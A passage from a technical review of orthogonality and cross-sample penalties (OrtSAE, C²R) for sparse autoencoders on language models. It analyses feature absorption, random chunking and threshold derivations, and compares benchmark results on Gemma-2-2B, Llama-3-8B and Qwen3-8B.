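| Chunks | Latents per chunk | Cosines per evaluation | Chance of meeting | Evaluations until 99% of pairs have met | Meetings during training |
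|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,384 | 1.07 billion | 0.25 | 17 | 12,200 |
| 8 | 8,192 | 0.54 billion | 0.125 | 35 | 6,100 |
| 16 | 4,096 | 0.27 billion | 0.062 | 72 | 3,100 |
| 32 | 2,048 | 0.13 billion | 0.031 | 146 | 1,500 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 0.07 billion | 0.016 | 293 | 760 |

As the number of chunks increased from 4 to 64, the average nearest-neighbour cosine rose from about 0.10 to 0.20, and the absorption rate rose from about 0.15 to 0.20. Composition, which Korznikov and colleagues measure with a meta-SAE, also rose slightly. The share of variance explained stayed at 0.77 to 0.78. Even with 64 chunks, OrtSAE had lower cosines and less absorption than an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the number of chunks.

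The rise in cosine is almost certainly real. When Jin and colleagues trained OrtSAE with five random seeds at an L0 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the average nearest-neighbour cosine was only ±0.0004. The interval for absorption was ±0.02, and single runs vary more than an average of five, so the 0.05 rise in absorption is much less certain. The absorption figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's main experiment, in which OrtSAE with eight chunks lowered absorption by 0.17, which the paper also reports as a 65% reduction. These two figures imply an absorption rate of about 0.09, well below the lowest value in the chunk test. This gap is at least as large as the effect of going from 4 chunks to 64.

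The test does not isolate the effect of missed pairs, because $\gamma$ stayed at 0.25 throughout. With 64 chunks, a given pair of latents shares a chunk a sixteenth as often as with four, so the average push on it is a sixteenth as strong. The pair still shares a chunk hundreds of times, so the higher cosines are more likely due to the weaker push than to pairs that were never compared. Raising $\gamma$ along with the number of chunks would help separate the two causes, though it would also strengthen the push on latents with many moderately similar neighbours.

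### Evidence on fixed and reshuffled chunks

Neither group reports an SAE trained with fixed chunks. Korznikov and colleagues varied the number of chunks and the schedule. Jin and colleagues removed other parts of their penalty and varied its weight, but kept the chunk size and shuffling the same. So the case for reshuffling in SAEs rests on the calculations above.

The closest experiment comes from image recognition. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, trained networks to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. Many of the numbers in such a network's output tend to rise and fall together, which makes them redundant. A technique called whitening transforms these numbers so that they are uncorrelated over a batch. It works only if the batch contains more inputs than there are numbers to whiten, so in practice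 it treats the numbers in separate groups, and correlations between groups remain.

Hua and colleagues compared fixed groups with groups that they reshuffled at random. In one test, they split the network's 512 outputs into eight groups of 64, the same number of groups as in the published SAE setting. Reshuffling lowered the average correlation between outputs and let them vary along more independent directions. It also raised the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the network's features, from 86.3% to 89.5% on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and from 40.4% to 46.0% on the harder Tiny ImageNet.

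The whitening results for group size also resemble OrtSAE's results for chunks. With reshuffling and 512 outputs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.5% for groups of 16, 88.8% for groups of 64 and 88.3% for groups of 128, so reshuffling did not fully compensate for very small groups. The comparison is limited because whitening acts on outputs over a batch, while OrtSAE's penalty acts on decoder directions. Whitening also completely removes correlations within a group at each step, while a penalty only discourages them.

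*Learning Decorrelated Representations Efficiently Using Fast Fourier Transform* (Shigeto, Shimbo and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect of permutation, with a different cause. To save time, the method adds up many correlations between outputs and penalizes only the sums. Positive and negative correlations can cancel in a sum, so the penalty can be near zero while the outputs are still strongly correlated. A new permutation for each batch changes which correlations are added together, so those that cancel in one batch are unlikely to cancel in all of them. Permutation raised accuracy on a 100-class image dataset from 59.6% to 79.9%.

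OrtSAE squares each latent's largest cosine separately, so the terms cannot cancel, and this gain of 20 points is weak evidence of what reshuffling does for an SAE. The experiment does show that reshuffling adds little training time. When Shigeto and colleagues permuted 2,048 outputs at every step, training took 1.4% longer.

### Other ways to choose pairs

Miller and colleagues also use a dictionary of 65,536 latents, and they penalize all pairs within a random sample of 1,024. Any given pair is sampled together about once in 4,100 steps, and the chance that it has never been sampled together falls below 1% after about 18,900 steps. Splitting the same dictionary into 64 random chunks of 1,024 would bring each pair together 64 times as often, but would require computing 64 times as many cosines. The two methods therefore cover the same number of pairs per cosine, but chunking includes every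 latent in every evaluation, while sampling leaves out 98% of them.

Sampling also suits their loss better than it would suit OrtSAE's. A random sample leaves the average direction of their gradient unchanged, so a larger weight can restore the full penalty on average. With a nearest-neighbour penalty, searching only part of the dictionary can change which neighbour is penalised, as the ranking calculation shows, and no single weight can correct for that.

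*Beyond SAEs* (2026) selects pairs of directions by their activity instead of at random. Its sparse coding method does not rely on a trained encoder alone to compute the activations for each input. On each input, the penalty pairs each active direction with its most similar active neighbour and ignores pairs whose cosine is below a set margin. For an SAE with 70 active latents per input and batches of 2,048, this would require about 10 million cosines per step, compared with 540 million for eight chunks.

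This rule compares co-firing duplicates on every input where they fire, not only when a shuffle puts them in the same chunk. But it never compares context-split duplicates, because they are never active together. Random chunks don't depend on activations, so both kinds of duplicate are compared equally often, however rare or common the latents are.

When two duplicate latents land in the same chunk, the effect depends on the penalty. Jin and colleagues call chunking an engineering optimization, and their comparison with OrtSAE supports this, since both methods used the same chunk size and five-step schedule. Over a full training run, either penalty would apply to a given pair of duplicates about 6,100 times. OrtSAE's penalty pushes the two directions apart each time. The penalty that Jin and colleagues use also depends on the latents' activations, so it can instead shift a shared feature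 onto one latent.

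## When does a cross-sample penalty merge duplicates?

L1 and TopK measure sparsity one input at a time, and on any single input a context-split pair is no different from one latent that covers the whole feature. Jin and colleagues' penalty, C²R (Cross-sample Consistency Regularization), measures each latent over a whole batch, where the two arrangements differ. The penalty is lower when context-split duplicates are merged, but it does not depend on how co-firing duplicates share a feature. For latents that overlap only in part, its effect depends on how much energy each has outside the overlap.

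### Norms over a batch

C²R starts from the norm of a latent's activations over all the inputs $x$ in a batch:

$$N_i = \sqrt{\sum_{x} z_i(x)^2}$$

A latent's batch norm $N_i$ is the square root of its activation energy, which is the sum of its squared activations over the batch. The penalty for a pair of latents is $N_1 + N_2$. Suppose a feature has strength 3 on one input and 4 on another. A single latent that covers both inputs has an energy of $9 + 16 = 25$ and a norm of 5. Two context-split duplicates that cover one input each have energies of 9 and 16, so their norms sum to $3 + 4 = 7$. Both arrangements have an L1 of 7 and use one latent per input, so only the sum of batch norms differs.

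The general rule is the Minkowski inequality, which for two lists of numbers $u$ and $v$ is

$$\lVert u + v\rVert_2 \le \lVert u\rVert_2 + \lVert v\rVert_2$$

In the example, $u = (3, 0)$ and $v = (0, 4)$ are the short sides of a right triangle, and $u + v = (3, 4)$ is its long side. The L1 norm also obeys the triangle inequality, but the two sides of the inequality are always equal when the entries are non-negative, so summing L1 over a batch would not help merge duplicates.

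The two sides of the L2 version are equal only when one latent's list of activations is a non-negative multiple of the other's, as happens with duplicates that fire together. If each copy fires at half strength, both have activations of (1.5, 2) and a norm of 2.5, for a total of 5. If they split the feature 1 to 3, the norms are 1.25 and 3.75, which also total 5. A single merged latent would have activations of (3, 4) and the same norm of 5, so this term does not favor merging them. Jin and colleagues restrict the strict inequality to vectors that are not aligned, but elsewhere they write as if it covered any feature spread over redundant latents.

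Copies in a trained SAE may not fire in exactly fixed proportion, but small deviations add little to the penalty. Suppose a feature has strength 4 on two inputs, and one copy fires at 2.2 on the first and 1.8 on the second, while the other fires at 1.8 and 2.2. Merging the copies would lower the penalty by only 0.5%, and so would splitting the strength equally between them on both inputs.

Context-split duplicates can also end up sharing activations equally instead of merging. Suppose the latent that covers the first input gives up a share $t$ of its activation there to the other latent, and receives a share $u$ of the other's activation on the second input. The penalty falls from 7 to 5 whenever $t + u = 1$. With $t = 1$ and $u = 0$, the second latent takes over everything, which is a merge. With both at 0.5, the two become co-firing duplicates. The batch norms penalize both outcomes equally,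 so any preference for a single latent has to come from the rest of the loss. BatchTopK's cutoff creates some preference for a single latent when one copy is weak.

The penalty also compares inputs only within a batch. If the inputs of strength 3 and 4 fall in different batches, the penalty is 3 in one batch and 4 in the other, whether or not the duplicates are merged. This limit matters mainly for rare features. Suppose two context-split duplicates each fire on one token in 10,000, and each batch has 2,048 randomly mixed tokens, the size that Jin and colleagues used. Both fire in about 3% of batches, and exactly one fires in about 30%. The penalty would therefore push this pair to merge in only about 210 of the roughly 6,100 evaluations in which the two latents share a chunk.

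### The loss for a whole dictionary

Applied to every pair, the sum of norms would do damage. Two unrelated features that never occur together can have norms of 3 and 4 as easily as two duplicates can, and the cost would fall in the same way if one latent took over both. Jin and colleagues therefore compare each latent only with its nearest neighbour, and weight the comparison by how similar the two directions are:

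$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C²R}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2\,\big(N_i + N_{j(i)}\big)$$

Here $j(i)$ is the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to that of latent $i$, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two, set to zero if it is negative. The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{C²R}}, \qquad \lambda = 5$$

with the neighbour search restricted to random chunks, as in OrtSAE. The factor $\rho_i^2$ works as a gate. It is 1 for exact copies, 0.25 at a cosine of 0.5, and 0 for perpendicular directions, so unrelated latents are mostly left alone.

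The gate also changes what lowers the loss. The table gives a pair's contribution to the sum, before division by $m$, for the feature with strengths 3 and 4. The pair counts twice because each latent is the other's nearest neighbour.

| Arrangement | $N_1 + N_2$ | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-split duplicates | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Co-firing duplicates, equal shares | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 | 1 | 10 |
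| Merged, spare latent's direction unchanged | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Merged, spare latent perpendicular | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Co-firing, spread to a right angle | 3.54 + 3.54 = 7.07 | 0 | 0 |

Merging a context-split pair lowers the penalty by 4, and moving the spare latent away lowers it by another 10, so most of the reduction comes from separation. The last row shows that the pair can also reach zero penalty without merging, as with OrtSAE.

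Before that point, however, C²R penalizes a merged pair slightly less than a pair spread evenly around the feature. With the directions 60° apart, the merged pair contributes 2.5 and the spread pair contributes 2.89. In general, the merged pair's contribution is $\cos(\theta/2)$ times the spread pair's, where $\theta$ is the angle between the spread latents. L1 slightly favors the merged pair in the same way, while OrtSAE's own penalty favors neither.

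### Two parts of the gradient

With $S$ for the sum of the two norms, the product rule splits the gradient of each term into two parts:

$$\nabla(\rho^2 S) = \rho^2\,\nabla S + S\,\nabla\rho^2$$

Jin and colleagues call the first part consistency pressure and the second implicit orthogonality pressure. The two act on different halves of the SAE, because the norms depend on activations, which the encoder computes, while the cosine depends only on decoder directions.

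The orthogonality part is OrtSAE's push multiplied by $S$, so its size is $S\sin 2\theta$, which is also zero for exact copies. Neither part therefore separates or merges exact duplicates that fire together.

Jin and colleagues intend the factor $S$ to protect rare and new latents, but it does so only when both latents in a pair are weak or inactive in the batch. $S$ adds the norms of both latents, so a rare latent paired with a common one is pushed as hard as the common one. This is the usual situation in absorption, where a specific latent overlaps with a general one. With the published weights, 5 for C²R and 0.25 for OrtSAE, C²R also pushes harder than OrtSAE on any pair for which $S$ exceeds 0.05.

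The consistency part lowers activations. Its gradient with respect to one activation is

$$\frac{\partial N_i}{\partial z_i(x)} = \frac{z_i(x)}{N_i}$$

which is never negative, so the penalty never directly raises an activation. Activation moves from one latent to another only because the penalty lowers both by different amounts and the reconstruction loss then makes up the shortfall. Suppose a general latent has a norm of 9.1 over the batch and a specific latent that overlaps with it has a norm of 1.4. Per unit of activation, the penalty presses on the specific latent more than six times as hard. As the specific latent weakens, part of the general direction goes missing from the reconstruction, and the general latent can supply it at less cost.

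The same formula makes the consistency part shrink rare latents more. A latent that fires at 4 on a single input in the batch has a norm of 4 and gets a push of 1. A latent that fires at 4 on 100 inputs has a norm of 40 and gets a push of 0.1 on each. When a latent represents its feature alone, balancing the penalty against the reconstruction loss reduces all its activations in the batch by the same percentage, whereas L1 subtracts the same amount from each. The percentage is higher for latents with smaller norms.

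Jin and colleagues worried about the opposite problem, that rare features might get too little of the penalty. They compared the frequency of each of 26 first-letter features with how often it was absorbed. The Pearson correlation was 0.30 ($p = 0.135$) and the rank correlation 0.40 ($p = 0.041$), so features for rarer letters were not absorbed more often, and were possibly absorbed less often. However, they describe the SAE only as a BatchTopK SAE. If they trained it without C²R, the result shows how absorption varies with frequency in an ordinary SAE and doesn't test the penalty. Even the rarest initial letters are far more common than many features in a dictionary of 65,536 latents.

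### How much sharing the pair cost allows

To find out when the sum of norms discourages absorption, Jin and colleagues return to the model behind their lemma about L1 and TopK, in which a second latent represents a perpendicular residual and has taken over a share $\alpha$ of the general feature on the inputs where both occur. Three energies, each summed over the batch, describe the situation:

- $A$ is the general feature's energy on inputs where it occurs alone.
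- $C$ is the general feature's energy on inputs that also contain the residual.
- $B$ is the residual's own energy.

The general latent keeps all of $A$ and a share $1 - \alpha$ of the activation behind $C$. The second latent carries the rest, together with the residual. The pair cost is therefore

$$f(\alpha) = \sqrt{A + (1-\alpha)^2 C} + \sqrt{\alpha^2 C + B}$$

and its slope is

$$f'(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha C}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 C + B}} - \frac{(1-\alpha)\,C}{\sqrt{A + (1-\alpha)^2 C}}$$

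More sharing raises the cost when the first fraction is the larger one. Dividing by $C$, squaring and multiplying out the denominators turns this into

$$\alpha^2 A + \alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2 C \;\ge\; \alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2 C + (1-\alpha)^2 B$$

The terms with $C$ cancel, and what remains is $\alpha\sqrt{A} \ge (1-\alpha)\sqrt{B}$. The cost is thus lowest at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B} + 1}$$

The penalty on the pair pushes the amount of sharing toward $\alpha^*$ from either side. The minimum is above zero because the second latent's norm combines two perpendicular parts, so it barely grows when that latent takes on a little of the general feature, while the general latent's norm falls immediately.

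In the SAEs that Jin and colleagues trained, the median of $A/B$ was 81.56, which puts $\alpha^*$ at about 0.10. With $B = 1$ and $C = 4$ the figures come out as follows. The last two columns add the gate, with the cosine that the model implies for each $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | General latent's norm | Second latent's norm | Pair cost | Squared cosine | Pair cost × squared cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
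| 0 | 9.25 | 1.00 | 10.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 9.21 | 1.02 | 10.23 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 9.09 | 1.41 | 10.50 | 0.50 | 5.25 |
| 1 | 9.03 | 2.24 | 11.27 | 0.80 | 9.01 |

At this ratio, a little sharing lowers the cost by only about 0.2%, and complete absorption is clearly worse. This changes at lower ratios. When $A = B$, the cost is lowest at $\alpha = 0.5$, and is the same for complete absorption as for no sharing. When $B$ is larger than $A$, complete absorption has a lower cost than no sharing. For example, with $A = 0.25$, $B = 1$ and $C = 4$, the cost is 3.06 without sharing and 2.74 with complete absorption.

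The gate largely fixes this, but the published condition leaves it out because it covers only the pair cost. As $\alpha$ falls, the second latent's direction turns away from the general one and the gate closes. In the same model, the product in the last column rises with $\alpha$ over the whole range, for any positive $A$, $B$ and $C$, so the complete C²R term for an isolated pair is lowest with no sharing. This result holds only while the two latents remain each other's nearest neighbours. It also assumes that the activations and the decoder direction change together, whereas the encoder's gradient treats the gate as fixed and follows the pair cost.

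Exact duplicates are the case $B = 0$, since the second latent then has no residual to represent. The pair cost becomes

$$f(\alpha) = \sqrt{A + (1-\alpha)^2 C} + \alpha\sqrt{C}$$

If $A$ is above zero, the penalty rises with $\alpha$, so it is lowest at $\alpha = 0$, where one latent carries all the activation. If $A$ is zero, the penalty is $\sqrt{C}$ for every $\alpha$. The penalty therefore favours merging if and only if the first latent fires somewhere without the second. The earlier example with energies 9 and 16 is the case $A = 9$, $C = 16$, $\alpha = 1$, and co-firing duplicates are the case $A = 0$. The gate doesn't change this, because the directions don't depend on the share.

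### The check on trained SAEs

Jin and colleagues offer two arguments that $A$ is usually much larger than $B$, and then a measurement. First, Leask and colleagues found that split latents keep a high cosine with their parent, so the general feature should be much stronger than the residual. Second, general features occur more often than specific ones, for which Jin and colleagues cite rates of 0.25 and 0.05 from Chanin and colleagues.

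Those two rates are settings of the toy model described earlier, not measurements from a language model. In the toy model, the general feature is alone on 20% of inputs and accompanied on 5%, always at equal strength, so $A/B = 4$ and $\alpha^* = 1/3$, which is not near zero.

The argument from cosines can be made more exact with two quantities from Suvorikova and colleagues. On the inputs with both features, let the general feature be $c$ times as strong as the specific one, and let $\varphi$ be the share of the general feature's total energy that lies on those inputs. Then

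$$\frac{A}{B} = c^2\,\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}$$

A high cosine between the absorbing latent and its parent means a large $c$, which raises the ratio. But absorption can also occur at low cosines. Gemma's "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction for an initial S. If the latent has absorbed the general feature completely, $c$ is also about 0.12, and $A$ exceeds $B$ only if the initial-S feature has at least 68 times as much energy on other tokens as on "short". To reach the median ratio of 81.56, it would need about 5,600 times as much. The gate would also reduce the penalty on such a pair to 1.4% of its full weight, and any latent with a closer direction would be compared instead.

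For the measurement, Jin and colleagues ran SAEs with 65,536 latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B on four million tokens from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. Of 4,555 absorption pairs, 88.1% had an $\alpha$ above the threshold. The median of 81.56 comes from a larger set of 4,947 pairs, and the researchers do not explain why the two sets differ. The share for the larger set would be 81% if none of the 392 missing pairs were above the threshold, and 89% if all of them were.

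The main text and the appendix also give different formulas for the threshold. The appendix has the formula derived above, with the 1 outside the root. Equation 13 in the main text has it inside:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B + 1}}$$

The difference is small at the median ratio but not at lower ones:

| $A/B$ | Correct threshold | Threshold as printed in the main text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
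| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 81.56 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

The printed threshold is always stricter than the correct one. Jin and colleagues label their plot of the results with equation 13, so they may have computed the share from the formula as printed. If they did, the correct share would be at least 88.1%.

The remaining 11.9% violate the condition, but this is less worrying than it sounds. They lie at low values of $\alpha$, which Jin and colleagues take to mean that neither feature carries a strong signal. A simpler reading is that the formula counts any pair below $\alpha^*$ as a violation, even if the two features share almost nothing. With $\alpha^*$ at 0.10, a pair at 0.05 counts as a violation although it is nearly free of absorption.

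Meeting the condition does not guarantee that absorption will disappear. It determines only the sign of the pair cost's slope, not whether the penalty is strong enough to overcome the rest of the loss. Every pair in the check was still an absorption pair when training ended. The check also concerns absorption rather than strict duplicates, for which $B$ would be zero. Jin and colleagues call their guarantee conditional and list an unconditional one as an open problem.

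The energies in the check also differ from those in training, because the check sums over four million tokens and the penalty sums over only 2,048 at a time. If a general feature occurs alone on one token in 10,000, about 81% of batches contain no such token. In those batches $A$ is zero, $\alpha^*$ is 1, and the pair cost favours complete absorption whatever the long-run ratio is.

### Where the model and training part ways

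The derivation varies $\alpha$ directly while holding the reconstruction fixed, which training cannot do. As under OrtSAE, a latent that is inactive on an input cannot learn from that input to replace the other latent. In the worked example, the pair cost is steepest at $\alpha = 1$, with a slope of 1.79, but the general latent gets no gradient there. C²R can weaken the other latent and turn its direction, but the two can merge only once the general latent fires, for another reason, on some of the inputs where it is now inactive.

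The derivation also inherits the lemma's assumption that the two features keep a constant ratio of strengths. For that case, Suvorikova and colleagues give the direction that a completely absorbing latent must have:

$$d_{\text{abs}} = \frac{h + c\,g}{\sqrt{1 + c^2}}$$

where $g$ and $h$ are the general and specific directions. Equation 6 of Jin and colleagues, the counterpart for any $\alpha$, does not fit their own activations. Swapping its reversed $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$ does not fully correct it, because the ratio of strengths is still missing. With a general strength of 4, a residual of 3 and $\alpha = 1$, the second latent has to add $4g + 3h$, so its direction must be $0.8g + 0.6h$. The swapped formula gives $g$ alone, which leaves the residual out. The formula that matches the activations is

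$$d_2 = \frac{h + \alpha c\,g}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2 c^2}}$$

The derivation of $\alpha^*$ uses only the activations, so the slip does not affect it.

When the ratio of $g$ to $h$ varies across inputs, no single direction can reconstruct them all exactly. For an input of $2g + 3h$, the best activation for the latent with direction $0.8g + 0.6h$ on its own is 3.4, which leaves a squared error of 1.44. The general latent cannot reduce this error, because the reconstruction already contains too much of $g$ and activations cannot be negative. The reconstruction loss alone then discourages absorption, and comparing norms at equal reconstruction no longer describes the whole trade-off.

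The two-latent result can also fail when a general feature has more than one specific companion, as it usually does. If ten specific latents have each absorbed part of the general feature, all ten have the general latent as their nearest neighbour, because in the constant-ratio model two specific latents are less similar to each other than to the general one. The general latent's norm then appears in eleven terms of the loss, while the norms of most specific latents appear in only one. This adds pressure to empty the general latent.

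Suppose the general feature never occurs alone, each input has exactly one of the ten specific features, and the general and specific features are equally strong. The calculated average term of the loss (in units where $B = C = 1$ for each specific feature) is 0 without sharing, 0.54 at $\alpha = 0.5$, about 0.75 at its peak near $\alpha = 0.84$, and 0.71 at $\alpha = 1$. The penalty therefore reduces sharing when $\alpha$ is below the peak, but above the peak it silences the general latent and completes the split. In this example, a small amount of energy on inputs where the general feature occurs alone is enough to remove the second low point at $\alpha = 1$.

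The loss distinguishes duplicates from other neighbours only by their cosine. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may therefore suppress legitimate distinctions when separate features have moderately similar directions. Latents that cover a curved feature are an even harder case. In the earlier example of 24 latents around a circle, the gate would apply 93% of the full penalty to neighbours that mark different positions.

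## How well do the penalties work on language models?

In tests on language models, OrtSAE and C²R usually cut feature absorption by more than half and lower the average nearest-neighbour cosine to about that of random directions. Reconstruction barely gets worse. C²R does somewhat better than OrtSAE, though the difference in absorption is uncertain. It is less clear how well the penalties reduce duplicates, because neither group counted them.

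### Set-up and measures

Korznikov et al. and Jin et al. used nearly the same setup for their main experiments. Both groups trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of web text. Both added their penalty to a BatchTopK SAE, so a plain BatchTopK SAE is the natural baseline. They also trained Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the input on their own.

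Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction captures. The KL score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the language model's next-token predictions when it replaces the original vector. It is 1 if the predictions stay the same and 0 if they are no better than with a vector of zeros. To measure interpretability, one language model describes when a latent fires, and another uses that description to predict when it fires on new text. The interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions.

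Both groups report the average nearest-neighbour cosine, which Jin and colleagues call "composition". Korznikov and colleagues use that word for the meta-SAE score, which they compute here with a meta-SAE a quarter of the dictionary's size. The tables below list the two measures separately.

The absorption rate comes from a spelling test in SAEBench. For each letter, a simple classifier picks out the latents that best indicate that a word starts with that letter. The rate is how often those latents fail to fire on such a word while a latent for the specific word carries the first-letter information. The test also gives a split count, the average number of latents the classifier needs per letter.

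This test is narrow because it covers 26 general features, all about spelling, in a dictionary of 65,536 latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the procedure to families of concepts. Korznikov and colleagues also mention tests on hierarchical concepts but report only one absorption rate for each SAE.

Counting how often a general latent fails to fire also misses partial absorption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) describes a "soft" form, in which the general latent still fires but more weakly when the specific one is strong. Matryoshka SAEs reduce complete absorption but remain prone to the soft form. A penalty could likewise lower the absorption rate by turning complete absorption into partial absorption.

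### OrtSAE against the baselines

At an L0 of 70, OrtSAE's absorption rate on layer 12 was 0.17 (65%) lower than BatchTopK's. Its composition score was 0.06 (15%) lower, and its average nearest-neighbour cosine was lower by a factor of 2.7. Its explained variance was about 0.77 to 0.78, slightly below BatchTopK's and about 2% above Matryoshka's.

The effect on the language model's predictions was tiny. Gemma's average prediction loss was 2.4533 without an SAE. Inserting an SAE raised it by 0.0779 for BatchTopK, 0.0786 for OrtSAE and 0.0788 for Matryoshka. An older ReLU SAE trained with an L1 penalty raised it by 0.2029.

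Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, again at an L0 of 70:

| Model | SAE | Explained variance | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Composition (meta-SAE) | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
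| Gemma-2-2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-8B | ReLU | 0.704 | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.490 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3-8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

OrtSAE lowered explained variance by 0.007 on both models and reduced absorption by 57% on Gemma and 53% on Llama. Composition fell by 31% on both, which is twice the reduction on layer 12. Matryoshka's absorption rate was about a sixth of OrtSAE's on Gemma and a third on Llama, but it lowered explained variance more.

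The low cosine similarity is weak evidence of better latents, because OrtSAE trains for it. A dictionary of random directions that had learned nothing would also score well, averaging about 0.09 by the earlier calculation.

Other common scores do not rule out a nearly random dictionary either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). Explained variance was a better guide, falling from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design when the directions were completely frozen. OrtSAE's small loss of explained variance is therefore good evidence that its directions are not arbitrary, which the low cosine alone could not show.

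The "9% more distinct features" in the OrtSAE paper's abstract refers to the comparison described earlier, in which 9% of OrtSAE's latents and 1.5% of BatchTopK's had no close match in the other SAE. It does not mean that OrtSAE found 9% more features.

### C²R over repeated runs

Jin and colleagues trained their own OrtSAE models, which makes their results an independent test of that method as well. Their main comparison, on Gemma's layer 12 at an L0 of 100, gives averages over five random seeds with 95% confidence intervals:

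| SAE | KL score | Interpretability | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption | Latents per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.9621 ± 0.0006 | 0.9311 ± 0.0098 | 0.3325 ± 0.0003 | 0.1908 ± 0.0240 | 1.0962 ± 0.0722 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 ± 0.0008 | 0.9311 ± 0.0120 | 0.1870 ± 0.0003 | 0.0360 ± 0.0066 | 1.0673 ± 0.0361 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 ± 0.0006 | 0.9297 ± 0.0082 | 0.1038 ± 0.0004 | 0.0819 ± 0.0203 | 1.0577 ± 0.0218 |
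| C²R | 0.9628 ± 0.0004 | 0.9309 ± 0.0052 | 0.0991 ± 0.0003 | 0.0656 ± 0.0185 | 1.0385 ± 0.0238 |

Both penalties clearly reduce absorption, by 57% for OrtSAE and 66% for C²R. The difference between the two is much less certain. OrtSAE's interval for absorption runs from 0.062 to 0.102 and C²R's from 0.047 to 0.084, so each contains the other's average. Their intervals also overlap for interpretability and for latents per letter. C²R is better by 0.005 on cosine and by 0.0013 on the KL score, and the intervals for these two measures do not overlap.

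The split count barely distinguishes the methods because this kind of splitting was already rare without a penalty. An average of 1.0385 over 26 letters means that one letter needed two latents and the rest needed one. BatchTopK's average of 1.0962 corresponds to only two or three extra latents.

These counts also suggest that the published intervals are too narrow. Each run's total must be a whole number of latents, so the averages for BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE could come from four runs but not from five. The intervals appear to span 1.96 standard errors on each side, but with so few runs they should span about 2.8 to 3.2. With wider intervals, the advantage over BatchTopK would remain, but the gap between OrtSAE and C²R would be even less certain.

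Further tests nevertheless favour C²R. Jin and colleagues changed the model, the layer, the amount of training data or its source, with one run per method each time. The absorption rates were:

| Setting | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.035 | 0.098 | 0.041 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
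| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, 1 billion tokens | 0.215 | 0.024 | 0.106 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, more varied text | 0.192 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 0.040 |

C²R had less absorption than OrtSAE in all five settings. If the methods were equally good, that would happen by chance about 3% of the time. So C²R probably has an advantage, but part of it may come from tuning, because Jin and colleagues report trying five weights for their own penalty and none for OrtSAE's.

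The Qwen result shows little about absorption, because the plain BatchTopK SAE already had almost none. On Qwen, C²R lowered the cosine from 0.268 to 0.068, almost exactly the value for random directions in a space of Qwen's size. On Llama, C²R lowered it from 0.333 to 0.082, while OrtSAE reached 0.120.

Matryoshka has a lower absorption rate than C²R in the repeated runs, on Llama and in the three further Gemma tests. Jin and colleagues nevertheless write that C²R has the lowest absorption in the repeated runs and on the 8B models. Elsewhere they limit the claim to methods that preserve reconstruction, which in their view excludes Matryoshka.

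Their own results only partly support that exclusion. In the repeated runs, Matryoshka's KL score was 0.0024 below BatchTopK's, but on Gemma's layer 20 it tied with C²R for the best score. On Qwen, C²R's score was closer to Matryoshka's than to BatchTopK's. Poorer reconstruction also doesn't have to mean poorer latents. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data with known features, Matryoshka SAEs matched the features best despite low explained variance.

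### How strong and how selective the penalty should be

To choose the weight $\lambda$, Jin and colleagues trained C²R at five strengths. They also removed two of its safeguards, the nearest-neighbour rule and the cosine gate, one at a time. All of these are single runs on Gemma's layer 12:

| SAE | KL score | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, no penalty | 0.960 | 0.332 | 0.199 |
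| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.105 | 0.061 |
| C²R, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.963 | 0.294 | 0.193 |
| C²R, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.964 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| C²R, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.963 | 0.168 | 0.135 |
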